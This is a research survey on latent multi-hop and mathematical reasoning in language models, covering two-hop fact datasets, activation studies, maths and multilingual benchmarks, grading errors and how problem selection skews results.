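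The table shows how often the bridge was found at the last token of the head entity, and how often the answer was found at the last token of the prompt, for three of the six models. It also gives the average layer where each first appeared.

| Model | Two-hop answer | Bridge found | Layer | Answer found | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (40 layers) | Right | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
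| | Wrong | 48% | 7.4 | 33% | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | Right | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| | Wrong | 46% | 11.9 | 40% | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80 layers) | Right | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| | Wrong | 57% | 29.2 | 50% | 35.9 |

The bridge appears before the answer, as it should if the model takes the two steps in order. It also appears nearly as often when these three models fail as when they succeed, so most failures probably happen after the model has recalled the bridge.

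Biran and colleagues suggest that models sometimes identify the bridge too late to use it. A model processes each prompt through its layers once, in order. If the fact about Lennon's wife is stored in early layers and the model identifies Lennon only later, it has already passed the layers it needs. The timing data give this some support, since the bridge appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models.

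Their better evidence comes from back-patching. They took an activation from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue. This gave the right answer for 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. These figures are generous because a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. The results show that the model often has what it needs to answer, but not that a user could get the answer without already knowing it.

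### A stricter check for shortcuts

Dropping part of a question reveals a shortcut only if one part alone is enough to produce the answer. For example, "Imagine" and "spouse" might each make Yoko Ono somewhat more likely but produce the right answer only together. That question would pass both filters.

SOCRATES is a later set of 7,232 cases with a stricter filter than TwoHopFact's. One example in its paper asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so many pages mention both her and the United States, and a model could answer correctly without retrieving the year.

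To prevent such shortcuts, the team searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed cases where the head entity and the answer appear in the same document. They also chose relations that reveal little about the answer, and removed cases where models seemed able to guess the answer from part of the question.

This filter gives better evidence than the behaviour of a single model, because it addresses the likely source of the shortcut. It is still a proxy, since companies don't publish the training data of most models, and a pair that is absent from these documents may be present in the data of the model under test. The filter also favours unusual pairs of facts, which may be harder to combine for other reasons.

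The main measure for SOCRATES is latent composability:

latent composability = (two-hop questions answered correctly when both single facts are known) / (cases where both single facts are known)

The model has to answer without writing any steps. The measure includes only questions for which the model knows each fact, so it separates combining facts from knowing them. The share of these questions that the model gets wrong is the compositionality gap, which Ofir Press and colleagues defined in 2023. The gap did not shrink as models grew.

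The best models reached about 80% latent composability when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. The bridge also appeared more often in the activations for question types with higher composability, which makes it more plausible that the models use the bridge when they answer correctly.

Like other numbers, years can also be harder to detect with the logit lens if a model splits them into several tokens. But that can't explain why the models' answers are wrong.

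### How the mix of questions determines the average

The dataset is extremely uneven:

| Bridge | Cases | Share of dataset | Latent composability of the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% | About 5% |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% | About 80% |
| Other | 91 | 1.3% | |

Suppose a model had exactly these two rates and knew every single fact. Its average over the year and country cases would be

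(0.05 × 6,975 + 0.80 × 166) / (6,975 + 166) ≈ 6.7%

Someone who saw only this number would conclude that the model can hardly combine facts. But the same model would score 42.5% if the dataset had equal numbers of years and countries.

The actual calculation is different because latent composability counts only cases where the model answers both single-fact questions correctly, so the weights change from model to model. If a model answered both correctly in all the country cases but in only a tenth of the year cases, its average would be about 19%, although it would be no better at combining the facts in either kind of case. A pooled score can therefore rise because a model answers fewer single-fact questions about birth years correctly. Results for SOCRATES are much easier to interpret when researchers report each type of bridge separately, with the number of cases counted.

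### What happens with invented facts?

Teaching a model invented facts is another way to rule out shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then tested them on two-hop questions about those facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. Success on invented facts is therefore clean evidence of two-hop reasoning, but failure may not tell us much about how a model uses facts it learned in the usual way.

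In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch, so the researchers knew everything the models had seen. The models learned all the single facts, but saw two-hop examples built from only some of them. They later answered new two-hop questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in two-hop examples, and improved if only the second fact had. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance throughout training.

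The lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly even when the model failed, so the problem was in the upper layers. When a model learns a single fact, its lower layers can retrieve the answer, and the upper layers only have to pass it on to the output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up a fact about an entity supplied by the lower layers.

Zhang and colleagues got around this by making the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four, so that activations pass through the same layers twice. These looped models did well on all the two-hop tests. The result is consistent with back-patching, which also allows a fact to be retrieved on a second pass through early layers.

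But looping doesn't always help. Zhang and Chen (*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, 2026) tested models on an invented corpus with questions whose bridge never appears in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer and a looped one answered almost none of them. Two of three new designs, which pass the bridge to the second loop as a token embedding, answered nearly all of them when trained to predict only the answer. When the models had to predict every token, as language models normally do, accuracy rose and then fell, even though they could still recall both single facts.

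If large models work in a similar way, a two-hop question partly tests whether the training text used its second fact in this kind of combination. That could help explain why countries do better than years. Ordinary text often describes a country indirectly and then says something about it, but people rarely do this with years. This is only a guess, and datasets of real facts can't easily test it because nobody knows which combinations were in a large model's training text.

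### Larger and newer models

The simplest way to make sure a model has both facts is to put them in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025) did this in *Physics of Language Models* with 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each of which he trained from scratch on at least a trillion tokens. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then matches each of three more people to someone in the first group who was born in the same year. For example, the prompt may include the facts that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model must then give Bob's birth year.

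Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Every type of model except the 8B transformers scored within five points of this. The 8B transformers scored about 50%, which a model could also get by ruling out one year and guessing between the other two. They lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Yet without unrelated text, all the models could retrieve a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time.

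Unlike the tests with TwoHopFact and SOCRATES, this one doesn't require the model to recall anything from training. It shows that models at this scale can barely combine facts, even when they can easily retrieve each one. Allen-Zhu tested the models before any fine-tuning and expects that larger models may do better.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 lookup tables for each hop and repeated the problem and tables several times. Without writing any steps, the model combined two or three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time.

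Greenblatt also built a dataset of questions that require models to recall facts. A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The intermediate answer is 86 and the final answer is radon. He chose facts with little connection to each other and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also left out phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

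The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly. "Filler" means that the numbers 1 to 300 follow the question in the prompt, which adds no information but gives the model more tokens to compute over.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60 | 34 |

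The Gemini results are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores.

The choice of facts also affects accuracy. On a smaller selection of better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini fell from 60% to 53%, narrowing the gap between them from 29 points to 1. Accuracy depends even more on whether the steps must be done in sequence. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when adding two facts it could recall in parallel, but 7.3% when it then had to name the element whose atomic number is the sum.

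Later models can handle more hops without writing out their reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) puts the limit at roughly four or five hops for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, including some rather obscure facts, and at two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this unwritten reasoning by task length instead of number of hops.

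One hypothesis in the Astra study is that looping makes this kind of reasoning much easier, because a looped model gets several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. That would fit the back-patching results. But OpenAI doesn't release Astra's weights, so outside researchers can't check whether the model loops or whether the bridges appear in its activations.

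## Which mathematics datasets cover the range from easy to hard?

English-language datasets of mathematics problems range from school arithmetic to international olympiads, and several have been translated. Like factual questions, mathematics problems get harder when they need more facts or more obscure ones, but they can also need a longer calculation or a method that the problem doesn't name. Their intermediate results come from calculation as well as memory, and their answers are usually short enough to check.

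| Dataset | Problems | Answer | Worked solutions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8,500 | A number | Yes, with each calculation marked | Turning a story into a few sums |
| MATH | 12,500 | A number or expression | Yes | Choosing a suitable technique |
| MATH-500 | 500 of the MATH problems | As in MATH | Yes | As in MATH |
| AIME | 30 a year | An integer from 0 to 999 | Not in the exam, but available online | Long chains of exact steps |
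| Omni-MATH | 4,428 | Almost any form | Yes, some from a public forum | Finding the key idea |

### The five datasets

GSM8K is the easiest. People wrote its problems from scratch, and each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The reference solution calculates 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each. Special brackets mark every calculation in the solutions, so a short program can extract the intermediate results, here 8 and 96. They can serve as labels for a probe if the model solves the problem using the same steps.

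*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) takes its problems from high-school competitions. In an easy one, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose. There are six pairs of different colours and one yellow pair, so the answer is 7. Harder problems have answers such as (1 − √2)/2. A program can check these answers, but they take several tokens, so comparing the logits of two answers is awkward.

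Each MATH problem has a level from 1 to 5 and belongs to one of seven subjects. The levels rank problems only within a subject, so a level 3 problem in precalculus may be harder than a level 3 problem in prealgebra.

MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 problems from the 5,000-problem MATH test set. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used the other 4,500 as additional training data. The small set takes little compute to run, but it has on average only about 14 problems for each combination of level and subject.

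The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is an exam for high-school students who did well in an earlier contest. It has 15 questions and two versions a year. The median student gets four to six right, according to *AIME* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI. Because every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, guessing almost never works and grading is simple. Each answer is a single token in Llama 3.1, though not in Qwen. MATH-500 and past AIME papers are public, so a model may recall the answers. Unpublished olympiad problems avoid this risk.

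*Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) is the hardest of the five sets. Most of its problems come from official contest pages, and 888 come from a forum where users post their own solutions, which annotators checked. Difficulty ratings run up to 10. GPT-4o supplied ratings for contests that had no published ones.

An Omni-MATH problem from a selection test for China's olympiad team starts with the numbers 1 to n in some order, a₁, …, aₙ. The solver must find the order that minimises

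Σ min(aᵢ, 2i − 1)

For n = 3, the limits 2i − 1 are 1, 3 and 5. The order 1, 2, 3 gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, while 3, 2, 1 gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is the minimum. A general solution requires noticing that large numbers should go with small limits, then proving that no other order gives a smaller sum.

### When is an olympiad answer correct?

The reference answer to this problem is a sum, Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1). GPT-5 answered ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉ (n(n + 1)/3 rounded up), which equals that sum for every n. Omni-Judge, the grading model that Gao and colleagues released with their dataset, marked GPT-5's answer wrong.

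Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) report this case in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*. Two mathematicians checked 100 of GPT-5's answers on which Omni-Judge and another grader, GPT-5 mini, disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where the dataset was not at fault. Graders also disagree more on harder problems. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro about 3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest problems and 12 points lower on the hardest.

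Such mistakes can also distort the results of experiments on activations. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognise when a model is about to answer wrongly. If many of the answers marked wrong are correct but written in an unusual form, the probe may learn to recognise the form rather than the error.

Ballon and colleagues also found 247 problems in Omni-MATH that have no exact, checkable answer or have other serious defects. Some ask for a proof or an estimate, and others refer to a missing figure. The cleaned version omits them, leaving 4,181 problems. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) drops similar items from Omni-MATH. It also uses OlympiadBench, another olympiad collection, but only the 674 English, text-only competition problems that have a final answer. Requiring a final answer makes grading practical, but olympiads mostly ask for proofs, and a model may guess a formula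 from small cases without being able to prove it.

### How well do current models do?

Ballon and colleagues call GSM8K and MATH saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. Even small open-weight models do well on GSM8K. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Ministral 3 8B solves 93% of the problems when it writes a reasoning trace. The median across the study's 29 models is 92% on GSM8K and 77% on MATH-500.

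The best models now also solve nearly all of AIME. On the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Vals AI's final ranking in April 2026 with 98.1%, and two models shared second place with 96.9%, a difference of less than one question. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on AIME. The best open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, got 95.6% and 92.6%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b got 86.0%, but Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that doesn't write long reasoning traces, got 16.0%.

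Omni-MATH leaves models somewhat more room to improve. In Gao and colleagues' 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored highest, at 60.5%. In January 2026, Ballon and colleagues reported that the best models scored around 85%. In May, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reported that no frontier model exceeded 91% without help from a worked solution. Some of the remaining errors probably come from faults in the problems or the grading.

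### How much does the written trace contribute?

Most of these scores depend on the model writing out its reasoning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with and without written reasoning.

| | GSM8K, no trace | GSM8K, trace | MATH, no trace | MATH, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 29 models | 25.9 | 91.9 | 22.3 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 23.1 | 91.1 | 16.8 | 84.3 |

The medians come from *Spontaneous reasoning*, which used MATH-500. The Qwen-7B figures come from *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), which tested 800 problems from each dataset. In that study, a trace raised Qwen-7B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than 5 points and did not change its score on the harder ARC science questions.

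Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern across 20 datasets in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*. Up to 95% of the gain from chain of thought on MMLU came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. But in 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse on MATH when writing out steps before answering.

Researchers who study latent reasoning can use the quarter of GSM8K problems that a typical model solves without writing out any steps. Problems that the model solves only when it writes out steps are more useful for research on reasoning traces, because on the others it may have computed the answer before writing the first step.

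Models sometimes reason despite an instruction to answer directly, which can make it hard to tell which problems belong in which group. *Spontaneous reasoning* compares asking a model for an immediate answer with forcing it to give one. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-122B got 51.2% when forced. When only asked, it got 11.4% under strict scoring and 40.2% when the scorer considered only the content of the answer. It got 96.8% with a reasoning trace, so under strict scoring the apparent gain from the trace is 46 points over the forced condition and 85 points over the asked condition.

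### Difficulty depends on the model

The MATH levels reflect how hard problems are for people, but for an experiment it matters more how often the model under study solves each problem.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, wanted problems that a model couldn't solve alone so that they could test what kind of help it needed. For their work on MATH-500 and AIME, they gave the model four attempts at each problem and kept only the problems where all four failed. The same rule selects very different sets for three open-weight models:

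| Model | Kept from MATH-500 | Kept from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 10 of 60 (16.7%) |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking disabled | 36 of 500 (7.2%) | 38 of 60 (63.3%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 345 of 500 (69.0%) | 58 of 60 (96.7%) |

MATH-500 contains almost no problems that are hard for gpt-oss-20b, but most of its problems are hard for Llama-3.2-1B. The description "hard mathematics problems" is therefore incomplete without the name of the model the problems are hard for.

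Other experiments need problems that a model solves only some of the time. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested which sentences in a trace affect the answer. They cut a trace off just before a sentence, had the model write the rest 100 times, and compared the final answers with those the model gave when the sentence was kept. If a model always solves the problem, it will reach the right answer either way, so every sentence will look unimportant. If it never solves the problem, the comparison can't show which sentences a correct answer depends on.

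Bogdan and colleagues ran a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and selected ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits except the first 6, which is 110 in binary and needs only three. The model initially works toward 20, and its success depends on whether it corrects for the first digit.

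The method requires a lot of computation, even for ten problems. Bogdan and colleagues used one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, with an average of 144 sentences per trace, so generating 100 continuations for every sentence would produce about 288,000 in total. The small selection limits the conclusions, since a model may work differently on problems it solves every time.

### Errors in screening

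Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 25–75% rule keeps problems with three to seven correct answers out of ten. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 90%, the chance that it gets seven or fewer right is

1 − (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1²) ≈ 0.07

The three terms in brackets are the chances of ten, nine and eight correct answers. So about 7% of such problems pass the screen even though they are too easy.

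This error rate matters if most of the problems are easy. Suppose that 1,000 problems include 300 that the model always solves, 600 that it solves 90% of the time and 100 that it solves half the time. The screen would keep about 42 of the 600 and 89 of the 100, so about a third of the selected problems would be too easy. Screening the selected problems again with ten fresh attempts would leave about 3 of the 42 and 79 of the 89. The second screen takes little compute because it covers only 131 problems.

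The same thing happened to Wang and colleagues with MATH-500. Qwen3-8B had failed all four attempts at each of the 35 problems they analysed, but it solved 16 of them at least once in eight new attempts, without any help. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing four attempts in a row, and then a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. Wang and colleagues therefore also used a stricter criterion, which required at least three correct attempts out of eight, and Qwen3-8B met it on 3 of the 35 problems.

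Some failures have more to do with token limits or answer format than with reasoning. Wang and colleagues' main set contains 354 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 85 at least once when each attempt was limited to about 4,000 tokens, and 143 when the limit was about 16,000. In a small trial on MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B put its answer in the required box in only 28 of 60 attempts, and the grader accepted none of them.

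Faulty problems can also make up a much larger share of a strong model's failures than of the dataset. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that less than 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors, but Qwen3.5-122B gets only 3.2% wrong when it writes a trace. If 2% of the problems were faulty and the model got all of those wrong, they would make up more than half of its failures. Researchers who want to study why a strong model fails should therefore check by hand the problems it never solves.

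### How the selection affects the findings

Wang and colleagues' main finding is that models often fail to combine steps they can do separately. GPT-5.4 wrote a roadmap of intermediate goals for each problem, and the researchers tested whether a model could reach each goal separately. They also gave the model the full problem with the roadmap, and then with the roadmap and the answers to all the intermediate goals. On 33 to 48% of the 354 problems, depending on the model, it could reach every goal separately but never solved the full problem, whatever help it got.

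These figures probably overstate how bad models are at putting steps together, because the researchers selected the 354 problems partly on the basis that a version of Qwen3-8B could reach every intermediate goal but failed the full problem. When they dropped the requirement about intermediate goals for MATH-500 and AIME, the same pattern appeared in none of the 35 MATH-500 problems and 1 of the 38 AIME problems. The change in selection may not fully explain the difference, because the roadmaps for these problems also had more than twice as many goals, and the model had to reach all of them. Grading errors also inflate the original figures. After Wang and colleagues removed the problems that an automated review flagged, the range fell to 24–37%.

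The benefit of a roadmap seems to depend less on how the problems were selected. With the correct roadmap, Qwen3-8B's success rate on the selected MATH-500 problems rose from 10.0% to 37.9% of attempts. With a roadmap for another problem, the rate was 7.9%. On the AIME problems, the correct roadmap raised the rate from 1.0% to 24.3%. Adding the intermediate answers improved the results little further, so much of the difficulty for this model seems to be working out which steps to take.

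A roadmap could also supply labels for probes, but the model may not follow it. Wang and colleagues checked whether the roadmaps' intermediate answers appeared in four models' unaided attempts at 50 of the NuminaMath problems. Excluding answers already in the problem statement, 9 to 13% appeared, compared with 1 to 2% in attempts at unrelated problems. These figures are minimums, because a model can write the same result in another form or leave it out.

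## Which datasets pose the same problems in many languages, and what do they show?

The same calculation solves a mathematics problem in English and in Swahili. If a model solves the English version but fails the Swahili one, the arithmetic alone can't be the reason. Researchers can also compare the model's activations on the two versions to see whether it does the calculation the same way. Both comparisons depend on the quality of the translations.

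### Seven datasets

MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) is the oldest of the seven. Freda Shi and colleagues released it in 2022, after professional translators had put 250 GSM8K problems into ten other languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), Peter, Vilar and colleagues corrected its errors and released the result as MGSM-Rev2.

The best models now solve nearly all of MGSM, so three datasets add harder problems. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) translates the AIME exams of 2024 and 2025. *MMATH* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines AIME problems with others from MATH-500 and China's national olympiad. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 125 problems at each of four levels, from school arithmetic to the hardest olympiads.

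Two datasets from 2026 follow the English dataset GSM-Symbolic in using templates, so that a program can change the names and numbers in a problem. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) covers nine languages, including Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) covers 15, including Icelandic and Marathi, and adapts currencies and units to each language.

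| Dataset | Problems per language | Languages, with English | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 250 | 11 | Professional translators |
| MGSM-Rev2 | 250 | 11 | As MGSM, but Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslated problems that most strong models failed |
| Multilingual AIME | 60 | 11 | GPT-4o-mini |
| MMATH | 374 | 10 | Drafts by a language model, revised by three models and then by people |
| PolyMath | 500 | 18 | Drafts by GPT-4o, corrected by language experts; existing translations for most of the easiest level |
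| MGSM-Pro | 1,240, from 248 templates | 9 | Drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked by native speakers |
| Multilingual GSM-Symbolic | 2,000, from 100 templates | 15 | Native speakers with help from language models |

Wang and colleagues translated every PolyMath problem from an English version, even though some of the problems come from Chinese exams. Accounts of how MMATH was translated differ. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* that GPT-4o-mini translated the problems. Luo and colleagues, who created MMATH, write that a model such as GPT-4 drafted each translation, and that GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-3 then revised it until all three approved it. Human annotators changed only 3% of the resulting translations.

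In PolyMath's third level, which consists of problems from AIME and similar contests, experts found content errors in 20% of GPT-4o's draft translations into Swahili, 17% of those into Thai and 2% of those into French. Multilingual AIME uses translations by a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. If that model made errors as often and nobody corrected them, about 12 of the 60 Swahili problems are faulty.

### Errors that look like language gaps

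Professional translators make mistakes too. In one MGSM problem, "every second glass" costs 60% of the full price, but the German version applies the discount to every glass after the first. Another problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, and the German version leaves out "not". A model that reads the German correctly will be marked wrong on both problems.

Graders add errors of their own. A widely used script treats every full stop as a decimal point, so it reads "2.000", a common way to write two thousand in French text, as 2. It also fails on Bengali numerals. Peter and colleagues measured the effects of better grading and of corrected problems:

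| Model and language | Original | Better grading | Better grading and corrected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, English | 98.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 91.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, English | 97.6 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 81.2 |

GPT-5's apparent weakness in French was almost entirely a measurement error. After both corrections, its scores in its best and worst languages differ by 1.6 points. The weakness of gpt-oss-20b in Swahili remains after the corrections, so it is probably real.

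According to *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026), the changes affected 15.8% of the problems on average. The changed problems include 22 of the English originals. Some of these were ambiguous, and one had a mistake in its wording, so that a correct calculation didn't lead to the reference answer.

Peter and colleagues looked for problems that most strong models failed, then revised them until models could solve them. This procedure partly accounts for the near-perfect scores of strong models, so it favours the conclusion that the gap disappears. The gains from better grading don't have this weakness. The method also misses errors that don't stop models from giving the intended answer. One German problem had "Thursday" in place of "Tuesday", but most models still answered as intended, so the team found the mistake only by reading the text. Such an error still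 matters in a study of activations, because the model has to resolve a contradiction that isn't in the English version.

Template datasets test whether models score as well when the numbers in a problem change. Xu and colleagues changed the numbers and added an irrelevant sentence, which lowered accuracy in every language. The median drop across five proprietary models was 4.7 points in Chinese, 7.5 in Swahili, 8.8 in English and 13.5 in Twi. The Twi result fits the team's conclusion that models are less robust in languages with little training text, but accuracy fell more in English than in Swahili. When Enevoldsen and colleagues tested other models, changing the numbers lowered scores least in English (1.7 points) and most in Russian (5.5), and the drop was unrelated to how much web text a language has.

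### The language of the trace

A model may write its reasoning trace in a different language from the question. Qi and colleagues told a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model which language to use on AIME problems, and it used that language only 46% of the time. When they asked for French traces on French questions, 97% of the traces were in English.

They then started the trace themselves with a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", translated into French and placed right after the trace's opening marker, and the model continued from there. Across 11 languages, this raised compliance from 46% to 98% but lowered accuracy from 26% to 17%. On MGSM, the model complied 94% of the time without the sentence, and adding it left accuracy about the same (70% before, 72% after).

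Other evidence suggests that models reason better when they can switch languages. On Thai problems in MMATH, a model of the same kind got 66% right when its trace was in another language and 22% when it was in Thai. But the model chose the language, so the problems in the two groups may differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues controlled the language on PolyMath problems and found that forcing English generally helped, while forcing the question's language usually hurt.

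Training can strengthen the habit. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in the right format regardless of language. The share of Chinese MMATH problems that it answered correctly and entirely in Chinese fell from 21.0% to 0.7%.

If researchers let the model choose which language to reason in, a comparison of Thai with English may compare two sets of English traces. They can force the model to use a particular language, but then they are studying something it rarely does by itself.

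### Does the model have the answer before it writes it?

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested whether models do latent reasoning, meaning that they work out the answer internally before writing it down, in all 11 languages of MGSM. They forced three open-weight models to use a chosen language. The models have 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek made them by training Qwen2.5 models on traces from its larger R1 model.

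They first had a model write a full trace in the language of the problem. They then kept only a fraction r of its sentences, closed the trace and asked for the number at once. For MGSM they did this at every tenth of the trace, and for multilingual AIME at every twentieth. They recorded two quantities at each cut:

- a(r) is the share of problems the model answers correctly when it sees a fraction r of the trace.
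- g(r) is the share of those correct cases in which the visible part of the trace already contains the answer.

If the answer is already there, the model may just be copying it. The latent reasoning score therefore discounts these cases:

score = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

Here is an invented example with ten problems and three cuts:

| Fraction kept, r | Correct | Answer already written | a(r) | g(r) | a(r)(1 − g(r)) |
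|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the share of all problems that the model gets right before the answer appears. Joining the three points with straight lines gives an area of 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4)/2 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.25, which is the score. The area under a(r) alone is 0.575.

The table gives the 32B model's results for seven of the languages.

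| Language | Area under a(r), MGSM | Score, MGSM | Score, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Smaller models scored lower. On MGSM, the 7B model scored 0.38 in English and 0.08 in Swahili. In languages including English, French and Chinese, models solved about a fifth of MGSM problems on the first attempt without any reasoning trace. Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is strong in languages with a lot of training text, weak in Swahili and Telugu, and almost undetectable on hard problems.

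Mistranslation probably explains little of the Swahili result, although the study used the uncorrected MGSM. In Peter and colleagues' tests, correcting the problems raised strong models' Swahili scores by only about 3 to 7 points.

### What the score measures

A low score can mean that the model seldom gets the answer early or that it seldom gets the answer at all. Dividing the score by the area under a(r) helps to separate the two. This gives 0.53/0.75, or 71%, in English and 0.30/0.38, or 79%, in Swahili. So when the 32B model is right in Swahili, it is at least as likely as in English to be right before the answer appears in the trace. The two languages differ mostly in accuracy. On AIME the English ratio is only 33%, so early answers make up a smaller share of the correct ones there.

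The score also counts correct answers that rely on steps the model has already written. In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies for 16 people. If the visible trace includes 4 × 2 = 8 and 8 × 12 = 96, the model only has to divide 96 by 16. A correct answer then counts fully towards latent reasoning, although the trace supplies two of the three steps. Only the cut at r = 0 tests whether the model can solve a problem without written steps.

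The same fraction of a trace can also be a different amount of text in each language. The 32B model's MGSM traces average 9 sentences in French and 20 in Swahili, so half a trace is about 4 sentences in French and 10 in Swahili. Liu and colleagues use automated text matching to find the answer in a trace, which can mistake an intermediate result for the answer. They consider this rare, but 15.2% of MGSM answers have a single digit, which may also appear as an intermediate result.

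The score is a poor way to compare models that differ in how they write, as the results for Nemotron-32B show most clearly. The team describes this model as a product of reinforcement learning. On cut English traces it is more accurate than the DeepSeek model, with an area of 0.88, yet its score is only 0.11. It often writes the correct answer in the first fifth of the trace and spends the rest checking. In Swahili its area is only 0.34, but its score is higher, at 0.18. Nemotron may do more latent reasoning in Swahili, but more likely it writes its English answers down sooner, which lowers the score however much it had worked out internally.

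### Is there an English-centred pathway?

Liu and colleagues next asked whether the models compute the answer in the same way in every language. They applied the logit lens to each layer and recorded the rank of the correct answer's first token among all possible next tokens. Within each model, the rank changed across layers in much the same way in all 11 languages.

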